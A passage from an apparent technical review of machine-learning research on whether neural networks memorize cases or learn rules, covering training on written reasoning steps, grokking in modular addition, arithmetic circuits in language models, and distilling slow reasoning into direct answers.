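Iterated amplification trains the model on subquestions as well as whole questions. In the addition example, the model would learn that 7 + 8 = 15, but the data wouldn't show that H used this fact to add 467 and 538. Suppose the developers add that information, so that each training example lists the digits and carries in order before the sum.

The steps make it much easier to rule out wrong methods. Suppose a wrong method gives the right answer to 99% of questions, but gets both the steps and the answer right on only half of them. With answers alone, it takes 459 random examples to reduce the chance of missing the error below 1%, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. With the steps, seven examples are enough, because 0.5⁷ is about 0.008. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measure the advantage as

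information per example = −log(probability that two methods agree on both the steps and the answer)

Measured with natural logarithms, this information is 0.69 for the wrong method in the example, and 0.01 if the data contain only answers. The number of examples needed is roughly inversely proportional to the information for the wrong method that is hardest to detect.

Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, asked how the number of examples needed to learn a procedure grows with its length when the procedure applies one rule repeatedly. If the data show only the answers, that number can grow in proportion to the length, but if they show every step, it does not depend on the length, as long as the possible rules are not too complex. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) shows that some problems that can't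 be learned from answers alone can be learned when the data include the results of simple subtasks. Each subtask must depend on only a few earlier results, as in column addition, where each column needs only two digits and one carry.

If the model also writes out the steps when people use it, it can compute more, because each written step goes back in as input and gives the model another pass through its layers. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, but if the number can grow as any power of the length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time.

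*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) proves that models can solve more problems when they write even slightly more steps. For any ε > 0 and any reasonable number of steps r(n) that is at least n, some problems can be solved with about r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with about r(n). Unlike the limit on a single pass, this result does not depend on an unproven conjecture. So for some problems, a model that shortens its working even modestly will fail on some cases.

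Training a model on correct steps does not ensure that it writes correct steps. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, trained small models on worked solutions to artificial school mathematics problems with up to 15 operations. On problems with 23 operations, the models answered 58% correctly, but 31.6% of those correct answers followed invalid working. A model can also benefit from training on steps that don't fit the problem. When the researchers paired each training problem with the working from a different one, models still correctly answered 82% of new problems of the practised lengths. Most of those correct answers were to short problems. On problems longer than those in training, the models did little better than if they had always answered zero.

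Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, got a different result with mazes. Models trained on records of searches through the wrong mazes did about as well as models trained on the right ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. The results may differ because the unfamiliar mazes had new layouts but the same overall size, while the harder mathematics problems required more steps than any in training. Correct working may matter most when a model has to continue a procedure for more steps than it did in training.

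## Tests of memorized cases against learned rules in neural networks

Researchers can't tell from scores on familiar kinds of question whether a network memorized cases or learned a rule, so they have tried two other approaches. Some remove a whole region of inputs from the training data and test the network on those inputs, much as Logan and Klapp switched people to letters they had not practised. Others examine the network's internal computations. Most of the networks in these studies learned from correct answers rather than from the outputs of an amplified procedure, but both kinds of test would also work on a distilled model.

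### A hole in the addition table

In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to add two numbers from 0 to 99. They left out the 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60, which form a square in the middle of a grid of all the sums, and then tested the model on them. The model still saw every number in training. For example, it saw 50 in 50 + 12 and 31 + 50, but it never saw 50 + 50.

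GPT-2 answered correctly near the edges of the held-out square but failed in the middle, a region Hu and colleagues call a hole. When they instead trained it on a random 70% of the grid, it got all the other sums right. This was less training data, so a shortage of data cannot explain the hole.

A random test misses the problem because nearly every test sum has a close neighbour in the training data. Away from the edges of the grid, a sum has eight neighbours, and each neighbour has a 70% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that all eight are missing is 0.3⁸, or about 1 in 15,000. In the removed square, 361 of the 441 sums have no neighbour in the training data, and the nearest training sum to 50 + 50 is 11 cells away. A network that works out answers from nearby sums can therefore pass the random test and fail in the square.

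The hole also appeared in four other tasks, including addition in base 9 and a word problem about chickens and rabbits. It grew with the size of the square and disappeared when the square was only 10 numbers wide. *Reasoning is Periodicity?* (2025) uses the same test to compare ordinary transformers with a design meant to capture periodic patterns better.

Hu and colleagues call a network case-based if it needs similar cases in training to answer correctly, whether or not it looks up anything like a stored record. This resembles Palmeri's account of dot counting, in which people respond to new patterns by their similarity to old ones, but not Logan's 1988 theory, which requires exact matches. But GPT-2 cannot simply have copied the answer to a neighbouring sum, because the answers to sums next to 50 + 50 usually differ from 100 by one. It must have combined information from several sums,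 as in the earlier example of averaging three-digit sums.

Larger models pretrained on ordinary text did better. Llama-2-7B, which has about 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2, got only 30% of the missing base-9 sums right when trained from scratch, compared with 92% in a random test. The pretrained version showed no clear hole, although its accuracy fell to 51% on six-digit numbers, which were longer than those in training. The hole returned when Hu and colleagues replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. The model had apparently not learned a method of base-9 addition that it could apply to any set of symbols.

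GPT-3.5 answered 97.5% of the missing base-9 sums correctly, compared with almost 100% in a random test, even though the missing square covered 18.5% of the grid. Hu and colleagues suggested that stronger models may be able to use more distant cases. That is possible, but if a network can rely on cases at any distance, success inside the square never counts against case-based reasoning, which makes the idea hard to refute. Similarity theories of human learning have the same problem.

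### When a step is missing

Hu and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to write out the steps of column addition before giving the answer. When they removed the same square of problems from the training data, the region where the network failed became two triangles. The network could add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48, which requires computing 4 + 4 + 1 in the tens column. They concluded that it was still relying on memorized cases.

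However, the square contained every sum that requires 4 + 4 + 1. A learner that adds by the school method, but stores a separate fact for each pair of digits with and without a carry, would also fail on 47 + 48, because it would have the right procedure but lack one of its 200 facts. The network evidently could not work out the missing fact from 4 + 4 = 8, as an adult could. This is closer to ACT-R's more specific compiled rules than to Logan's instances, except that the network had no general rule to fall back on.

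Some of Llama-2-7B's errors in base 9 suggest the same conclusion. It answered 501, 502 and 503 to 400 + 401, 400 + 402 and 400 + 403, where the correct answers are 801, 802 and 803. Only the first digit is wrong. The square removed from training contained every sum in which both numbers begin with 4, but the network had practised 4 + 4 in the other columns. It behaved as if it had learned separate facts for each column. Hu and colleagues instead attribute these errors to reliance on closely related sums.

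*A Study of Rule Omission in Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2025) removed whole rules from the training data for a set of visual puzzles. With one rule removed, one model solved 93% of the puzzles that used familiar rules and 47% of those that used the missing rule. With two removed, it solved 93% and 31%. The study attributes the gap to memorized patterns. But even a perfect rule learner can't know a rule that was never in its data, so the gap is weak evidence of how the network stored the rules it did learn.

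Hu and colleagues had more success when they taught models to recite the rule for each step before applying it. After training on only 100 such examples, with numbers of up to five digits, GPT-3.5 was more than 95% accurate on 12-digit sums. Its remaining errors were mostly mistakes in basic operations, such as removing the wrong number of digits from a list. The model resembled Anderson's beginner, who retrieves an instruction and then carries it out, because it still had to write out every instruction and had not compiled them into a fast skill.

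### Longer problems

Researchers can also test a network on problems larger than any it was trained on. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Training it on written steps did not prevent this, and neither did continuing to train it long after its accuracy had levelled off.

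To find out why, Dziri and colleagues broke each problem into its intermediate results. For 7 × 49, these include 7 × 9 = 63, the carried 6, and 7 × 4 + 6 = 34. They checked how often the whole calculation behind each result had appeared in training. These calculations had appeared much more often for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They concluded that the model was matching fragments of old solutions instead of applying a general method.

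A stored fragment is most like the ACT-R rule for adding 1, 2 and any third number, which already contains the sum of 1 and 2. It is neither an instance of a whole problem nor a general rule. But the evidence that the model used stored fragments is only a correlation. Fragments that are common in training may also be easier to compute, and Dziri and colleagues could not inspect the model to see what it was using.

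Failure on long problems can also have a simpler cause. If a network makes an error at each step with probability ε, and the errors are independent, the chance of completing n steps correctly is

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If each step independently has a 1% chance of error, the chance of getting every step right is 90% after 10 steps and 37% after 100. A network that had learned the right method but made occasional errors would therefore also do much worse on long problems. Dziri and colleagues used this argument to explain why transformers struggle with long problems, but it also makes such failures weaker evidence of memorization.

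Correct answers can be misleading too. When the model multiplied four-digit numbers by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of its correct answers followed working that contained at least one error. It may have remembered some of these products from its earlier training. Even a stated rule may be little more than a list of cases. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) found that models, including OpenAI's o3, sometimes "explained" a set of visual puzzles by describing each example separately. Such a rule can still give the right answer to the next puzzle by coincidence.

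Transformers can sometimes solve problems longer than those they were trained on. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), networks learned to follow a chain of connected points and were rewarded only for the correct final answer. In one experiment, networks trained on problems of at most four steps solved every test problem, including those that needed up to 11, by moving along the chain one link at a time. This is process-based learning of the kind Anderson described. However, the task repeats one very simple step, whereas long multiplication combines several.

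### When an extra example does harm

*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) adapted a method from psychology. Suppose green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. A learner sees a green diamond called "dax" and a purple diamond called "fep", and then has to name a green circle. The colour rule and similarity to the examples both favour "dax".

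Now suppose that the learner has also seen a purple circle called "fep". Someone following the colour rule still says "dax". But someone who judges by overall similarity is now torn, because the green circle has its colour in common with a dax and its shape in common with a fep. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore measured

exemplar bias = accuracy without the extra examples − accuracy with them

Researchers trained a small network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and used the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When no training review contained the word, the network correctly classified 84% of the test reviews that did. Accuracy fell to 30% when they added training reviews that contained "film" and had the opposite sentiment to the test reviews. Networks that classified photographs showed a similar effect. One correctly identified 60% of blond men as men when trained on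 the full set of pictures, and 75% when the researchers first removed all the pictures of blond women.

Although the added reviews made "film" a partly reliable sign of one sentiment, this correlation does not seem to fully explain the harm. In further tests on photographs and artificial data, other training sets with the same correlation did much less harm. The results resemble those of Allen and Brooks's experiment with imaginary animals, in which people knew a rule and still followed a misleading resemblance. They are weaker evidence about rules, because Dasgupta and colleagues follow Pothos in defining a rule as a decision that uses few features. Hahn's objection to that definition applies here too, since a network could ignore an object's shape without having any rule about colour.

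### From memorizing to a general method

Researchers can check whether a network has a general method by trying to reconstruct its computation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for a one-layer transformer that added numbers modulo 113, where numbers run from 0 to 112 and then restart at 0, so 55 + 71 = 13. The researchers trained the network on a random 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

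The network soon got all the training sums right and nearly all the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such delayed improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network treated addition as rotation. Imagine a dial with 113 marks. Turning the pointer 55 marks and then another 71 takes it once around the dial and on to 13. The network represented each number by the sine and cosine of an angle, and combined the angles with the standard identity

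cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for the sine. It then scored each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. The number k sets how far the pointer turns for each unit, and the network mainly used the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It needs several because a single value barely separates some wrong answers from the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, but with k = 35 it scores −0.99. If all five values counted equally, the correct answer would total 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

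Removing any of the five values made the network much worse, while removing everything else from its output made it slightly better. This is strong evidence that the network used the rotation method, because a description that just happened to fit the answers would not predict both results.

Nanda and colleagues then examined earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network was memorizing and did not depend on the five values. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them more and more, even for the training sums, but its answers to other sums were still poor. Accuracy on the other sums jumped only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when the memorized solution disappeared. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorized solution, which interferes with the general one until training removes it.

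This reverses the order in Logan's theory, where stored answers come last. It doesn't match Anderson's theory either, because the network had no instructions to compile. The closest human parallel is the date task, in which people first worked from a memorized example and later from a rule. But those people gained stored answers as they practised, while the network lost its own.

The network lost its stored answers because of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights of its connections during training. One general method needs smaller weights than thousands of stored answers, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks kept memorizing. With enough training data, they learned the general method without delay. More varied practice also prepared people better for new letter sums, but not because of anything like weight decay.

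According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorizing and general solutions. They correctly predicted that a network could go back to memorizing, which they called ungrokking.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes grokking as a change from rote memorization to principled understanding. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that this change depends on which sums are missing from the training set. In a similar experiment with addition modulo 59, they left out a square block of the addition table instead of random sums. The training set was larger than in the random version, where the network had reached 100% accuracy, but in all five runs the network still got some sums inside the square wrong.

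A network that fully used the rotation method should have no hole, because the method works equally well for every pair of numbers. Hu and colleagues did not report how their networks computed answers, so the networks may have learned a different method or an incomplete version of this one. Their result shows that the same kind of network, with nearly the same training, can fail to learn a method that works for every pair, but it doesn't show that Nanda and colleagues misread their network.

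Networks that succeed at the same task can use different methods. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two methods for modular addition, the "Clock" method, which adds angles, and a less familiar one called "Pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task.

### Arithmetic in large language models

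Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four of these models do arithmetic, concentrating on Llama3-8B. To find which parts of a model matter for a problem such as 226 − 68, they replaced one part's activity at a time with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for correct answers.

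Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and others to an even first number or to numbers in a certain range. Many of them slightly raised the probability of every answer that fit their pattern. In an invented example, one neuron raises the probability of answers from 150 to 180, another does so for answers from 130 to 160, and a third for answers that end in 8. The correct answer, 158, gets the largest increase because it fits all three patterns, although none of the neurons computes the subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

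The researchers tested the idea by switching off all the neurons for one pattern. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern, initially 95%, fell by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it did on other problems. Switching off the neurons for several patterns that fit the same problem lowered accuracy much more. When the model made mistakes, it had enough relevant neurons, but they gave the correct answer too little support.

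Nikankin and colleagues studied published versions of Pythia-6.9B from different points in its training and found that these patterns built up gradually. They found no sudden change like grokking and no earlier method that the patterns replaced. But they could only study versions that were already fairly good at arithmetic, so they may have missed an earlier stage of memorization.

Neither human account fits these results well. Each neuron has a condition and an effect, like a production rule, but ACT-R fires one rule at a time, while many of these neurons act together and none gives the whole answer. Unlike Logan's instances, the neurons do not store past problems. The way the network combines many weak pieces of evidence is closer to the exemplar-based random walk, but in that model each piece comes from a particular remembered item.

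All four models represent a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes column addition difficult. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might use a different method. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add multi-digit numbers and verified its whole method, including rare cases, with no known way for it to fail. That method is closer to a compiled general procedure. In related work, Quirke and Barez found that such models process the digits in parallel and use different methods in different columns, unlike a person adding on paper.

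*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examines how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers. It describes separate circuits for the last digit of a sum and for its approximate size. Circuits are the processes by which features, the interpretable building blocks of a model's computation, interact. When the model adds 36 and 59, for example, one circuit can determine that the answer ends in 5 while another places it in the nineties, so the answer must be 95.

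A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and makes answers ending in 5 more likely. This works like a small lookup table, but each entry covers many sums. A person who had compiled the fact 6 + 9 = 15 into a rule for the last column could do the same. The model also uses some of its addition features in very different contexts that require a sum. This resembles Taatgen's later theory, in which practice creates units that carry over to other tasks, but his theory does not include two circuits that work on different parts of an answer at once.

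The Transformer Circuits Thread study presents only cases where its methods revealed an interesting mechanism, and reports that in many others they did not. It shows that a large model can reuse part of a calculation, but not how often.

### Which documents a model learned from

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at the training data instead of the network's internal computation. They asked which documents had made two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, more likely to give particular answers. The direct method would be to remove each document and train the model again, which is far too expensive. They estimated the effect with the formula

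influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights. ∇L(x, θ) describes how the error on the document changes with the weights, and ∇f(θ) describes how a measure of the model's answer changes with them. H describes how the error on the whole training set curves around the current weights, and so how far one document can move them.

They applied this to five million documents, a small sample of the training data, and to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model. The mathematical questions involved simple arithmetic, the slope of a line or linear equations, and the models wrote out their steps. The answers to factual questions appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The answers to mathematical questions almost never appeared there, even when they were elsewhere in the sample.

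Documents that influenced the answer to one mathematical question tended to influence answers to others of the same type. Many of the most influential documents showed how to solve these problems, often in computer code. Individual documents also had less influence on these answers than on answers to factual questions. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from many examples and were not retrieving answers.

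This contrast resembles Anderson's distinction between declarative and procedural knowledge. The factual answers depended more on particular documents, as a remembered answer in Logan's theory depends on particular encounters. But the study is better evidence of where an ability came from than of how the model uses it. A bag of heuristics learned from thousands of documents would also depend only slightly on each one, and would not need the answer to appear in any of them. The results therefore count against recall of whole answers, but do not show that a model follows the procedure described in its training documents.

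*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tested more directly whether procedures in the training data help. It first trained models on abstract data generated by simple algorithms, and only then on ordinary language, code or mathematics. The early training improved later learning in several of these areas and at several model sizes. The abstract data contained no facts about the later subjects, so the models cannot have benefited by storing answers to later questions and must have learned something more general about handling information.

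## Training a model to answer without the working

Few of the networks in these studies learned from a slower procedure, but Christiano and colleagues trained networks this way on five small tasks. Other researchers have since trained language models to give directly the answers they would otherwise reach through written reasoning.

### What the amplification experiments could test

Besides repeated permutations, the tasks were evaluating a variable defined in terms of other variables, finding the shortest path between two points, finding the label shared by a group of connected points, and adding up a function over all inputs that match a pattern. In the last task, each input has six binary digits, and a question might ask for the sum over all inputs of the form 0??1??, where each question mark can be 0 or 1. H replaces the first question mark with 0 and then with 1, gets the two smaller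 sums from X, and adds them. The program that played H answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries for each task, and the model that imitated H answered the rest. Training with amplification took about twice as much computation per question as training on correct answers.

The networks began with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones, up to size 64, whenever they reached 85% accuracy. A third of the test problems had size 8, a third had size 64 and the rest were in between, so the test included no sizes beyond those in training. For permutations, training also covered every number of repetitions from 2 to 63. The tests therefore show that the networks mostly answered correctly for new permutations and graphs of familiar sizes. Christiano and colleagues could have left out, say, 40 to 50 repetitions and tested the networks on those, as Hu and colleagues later did with a block of sums.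 Testing larger permutations would have required a new way of naming the elements, because each name was a pair of symbols drawn from a set of eight, which allows only 64 names.

Networks trained on correct answers did at least as well, although nothing in their training came from halving. Success is therefore no evidence that a network learned to halve. Each network had only six layers for reading the permutation and three for answering the question, so it probably could not apply the permutation 63 times in a row. It may have learned a shortcut, such as computing where every element ends up after two steps, then four, then eight.

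### Distilling slow prompting methods

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) did something similar with a large language model, Llama-2-70B-chat, in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*. Psychologists call slow, deliberate thinking System 2 and fast, automatic thinking System 1. Yu and colleagues compared their method to human automaticity and described a familiar drive as becoming "compiled", which is also Anderson's word. But their training data contained only questions and answers, so the model had no steps to compile.

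They first had the model answer questions by a slow method, without telling it the correct answers. For most tasks, they kept only answers that the model gave consistently, either over several attempts or when they swapped the order of the options. They then discarded the working and trained the same model to give these answers directly.

| Slow method | Task | Direct answers, before training | Slow method | Distilled model |
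|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Join the last letters of words | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% |
| Rephrase the question, then answer | Keep track of coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% |
| Remove misleading text, then answer | Trivia questions with a biased hint | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% |
| Score two replies on several criteria | Agree with people on the better reply | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% |
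| Score two replies on several criteria | The same, on a less familiar set of questions | 28.1% | 64.5% | 72.4% |
| Reason step by step | School mathematics problems | 7.6% (after eight examples) | 52.8% | 7.1% |

The method for comparing replies most resembles an amplified procedure. The model lists criteria, scores the replies on each one in a separate call and averages the scores. This took about 2,100 tokens (words or parts of words) per comparison, and the distilled model used four. Swapping the order of the replies changed the distilled model's verdict 12% of the time, compared with 30% for the slow method. The distilled model was more consistent partly because Yu and colleagues had removed every training example whose verdict depended on the order.

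The filtering also helps explain how a distilled model can do better than the method it learned from. On the last-letter task, each training answer was the most common of eight attempts. Without this vote, the distilled model reached 87.5% instead of 98%. Even training the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised its accuracy from 30% to 69.5%. Much of the gain therefore did not depend on rephrasing. The training set had only 200 problems, so the model could probably already pick out letters and mainly needed to learn what the question meant. Similarly, on the coin task, adding "Flip means reverse" to the question raised the accuracy of direct answers from 56% to 67%.

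Distillation failed completely on mathematics problems, which require several steps that depend on one another. Yu and colleagues suggested that these problems need a very different kind of reasoning. But the training set was also small, with only 7,461 questions, and 43% of its answers were wrong even after a vote among ten attempts.

### Removing the working a little at a time

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) first trained GPT-2 Small to write out the working for multiplication problems, using 808,000 examples. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the written steps before an answer.) For 12 × 34, the model wrote 48 + 360 before answering 408. They then removed the first eight tokens of working, continued training, removed eight more, and so on until the model had to answer immediately.

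| Length of both numbers | Trained on answers only | Working removed gradually | Writes full working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 digits | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7 digits | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 digits | 0% | 99% | 100% |

When multiplying nine-digit numbers, the model was 11 times as fast as one that wrote out its working. It cannot have relied on stored products, because the training problems made up only about a trillionth of all pairs of nine-digit numbers. It also could not have estimated the answer from similar problems, because it had to get every digit of a 17- or 18-digit number right. This is good evidence that it had learned to multiply nine-digit numbers in general. But Deng and colleagues trained and tested each model on numbers of a single length, so the results do not show whether this model could also multiply eight-digit numbers.

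Removing the steps gradually is closer to Anderson's account of practice than training on answers alone, but Deng and colleagues removed them on a fixed schedule rather than as each shortcut proved useful. In one run, which removed eight tokens at a time, accuracy fell to zero and then recovered. When they removed 16 at a time, it did not recover. Two runs on nine-digit numbers differed only in their random starting point, but one succeeded and the other failed. A successful model may have no slow method left to fall back on, though Deng and colleagues suggested training models to answer both with and without the steps.

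Deng and colleagues also found tasks that the model could not fully learn to do without working. With 11-digit numbers, it was still more than 70% accurate after they removed part of the working, and four times as fast as with all of it, but it still needed some working. On school mathematics problems, a larger model, Mistral 7B, got 38% right after training on answers only, 51% after gradual removal of the working, and 68% with full working. Yu and colleagues got only 7% from training on answers alone. Deng and colleagues used a different model, but they also had 378,000 training problems, so Yu and colleagues' failure may have had as much to do with their data as with the kind of reasoning.

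Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, examined what a network learns from gradual removal. Their two-layer network multiplied four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy, while the same network trained on answers only got less than 1% right. A 12-layer network trained on answers only did no better. To find one digit of a product, it is enough to know

column total = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ for all i + j = k) + carry from the column before

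Here aᵢ and bⱼ are digits of the two numbers, counted from the right starting at 0, and k is the column. For 12 × 34, the units column gives 2 × 4 = 8. The tens column gives 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds column gives 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, and the answer is 408.

The network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions in the text. Its second layer retrieved the pairs needed for the current column. Bai and colleagues could also estimate the column totals much more accurately from this network's internal activity than from that of the network trained only on answers. The answer-only network learned the digits at both ends of the product but never the four in the middle, most of which depend on many pairs.

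Besides learning the answers, the successful network seems to have kept much of the intermediate information from the written working and reorganized it to suit its layers. The written working multiplied the whole of one number by each digit of the other in turn, while the network combined single-digit products column by column. The evidence comes largely from what Bai and colleagues could read from the network's activity, so it is less direct than Nanda and colleagues' tests, which removed parts of the computation.

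Bai and colleagues found that a network could also learn to multiply perfectly without written steps when they trained it to predict the column totals internally along with the answer. *SIM-CoT* (2025) likewise trains a model on each of its hidden steps and finds that this makes learning more stable. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that multiplication does not inherently require combining distant information. When the digit products are laid out in a two-dimensional grid, each step needs only nearby values, and a network with 321 parameters is enough. So multiplication is hard for transformers partly because they read the numbers as a single line of text.

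### Silent steps and shortcuts

Training on answers alone can sometimes produce a step-by-step method. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer network on problems such as

a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, c = ?

The problems used arithmetic in which numbers restart at 0 after 22, and the training problems had up to five steps. When the equations always came in the order needed to solve them, the network solved every test problem of a length it had trained on, 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven. Lin, Xie and colleagues had excluded test problems that began with the same calculations as a training problem, so the network could not have recalled partial results from training.

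They also traced how the network found its answers by replacing parts of its internal activity, as Nikankin and colleagues did. Each intermediate result passed from one equation to the next. When they blocked the network's access to earlier equations, it failed completely, but it recovered quickly once it had access to the previous one.

A network trained on shuffled equations learned something quite different. It solved only about 40% of five-step problems, even when the equations were in the convenient order. Its success depended on whether the problem subtracted a variable. If b = a − 3, the network can get the right answer by adding and subtracting the numbers in order, as in 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If b = 3 − a, this shortcut fails, because b is −5, or 18 on this scale, and c is 22. The network solved at least 90% of five-step problems that never subtracted a variable, 20% or less of those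 that did so once, and 3% or less of those that did so four times.

Several large language models showed the same weakness on three-step problems when they had to answer without writing anything down. The accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, fell from nearly 100% to about 30% as more of the equations subtracted a variable. Lin, Xie and colleagues concluded that language models reason silently using shortcuts. They count the network trained on ordered equations as an example, because the fixed order meant it did not have to track the variables. This conclusion seems too broad, because a network that computes each intermediate result and uses it in the next step has learned a procedure, even if it works only for one particular layout.

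The shuffled problems may also have needed a different kind of training. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) cites studies in which networks learned to combine facts without writing out the steps only after grokking, or only when their training included questions that combined several facts. Lin, Xie and colleagues found the same weakness with more data and with other models, but their networks had to learn the steps from the answers. Gradually removing written steps might have worked better, as it did for multiplication.

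When each training problem used only one set of letters for its variables, the network could not reliably solve the same problem with different letters. Training on two sets per problem was enough to correct this.

### When the rules change

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of training a model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it makes its own attempts and receives a reward when they succeed. One task was a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task was navigating a city. The model practised with directions such as "north", then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. In both tests, the instructions stated the new rule.

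Both methods started from the same model. With the new directions, it initially made 80.8% of its moves correctly. Reinforcement learning raised this to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 1.3%. In the card game, reinforcement learning raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.0%, while fine-tuning lowered it to 3.4%. Reinforcement learning needed some fine-tuning first, because the original model's replies were too disorganized to earn rewards. It also could not restore the performance of a model that had been fine-tuned too much.

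These results do not fully support the word "memorizes" in the title. Someone who has learned a general rule may also keep applying it after it changes, as Ben did when he had to skip vowels. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this possibility with the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They gave fine-tuned models new instructions but scored their answers by the old ones. On Sokoban, and for one of the models on the card game, the success rate was close to the rate on the original task. In these cases the models could still solve the problems but ignored the change in the instructions, which had never varied during training.

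When Lin, Sang and colleagues varied the instructions in the training data, for example by using random words for "up" and "down", the models handled new instructions much better. Models trained only on answers still did much worse on harder puzzles, with larger grids or more boxes, and training them on full working helped considerably. Combining varied instructions with full working matched or exceeded the results of reinforcement learning. However, Lin, Sang and colleagues took the working from the correct solutions of a model they had first trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. Their results therefore show that supervised fine-tuning can pass on what a model has learned through reinforcement learning, which is useful for distillation, but not that it can replace reinforcement learning.

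More recent studies also tend to reject a simple contrast between the two methods. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the data for supervised fine-tuning to narrow the gap in generalization. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) finds that models trained on long written reasoning first get worse on other kinds of problem but eventually do better than before. Researchers who stop training early could therefore mistake a temporary decline for a failure to generalize. Weaker models may copy the length of the reasoning without learning what makes it work.

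### Learning from the student's own attempts

Full working gives a student model much more information than answers alone, but it usually includes only steps the teacher would write. Suppose a student adding 467 and 538 forgets to carry the 1 from 7 + 8. If the teacher never makes this mistake, no training example shows how to notice the error or continue after it. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains that such a student has trouble recovering, so its errors can accumulate from step to step.

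In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution itself, and the teacher indicates at each point what it would have written next. Both kinds of distillation can use the same measure:

loss = average over texts of Σₜ D(teacher's next-word probabilities at step t, student's next-word probabilities at step t)

D measures the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The teacher generates the texts in off-policy distillation, and the student generates them in on-policy distillation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) compares the two methods by changing only which model generates the texts.

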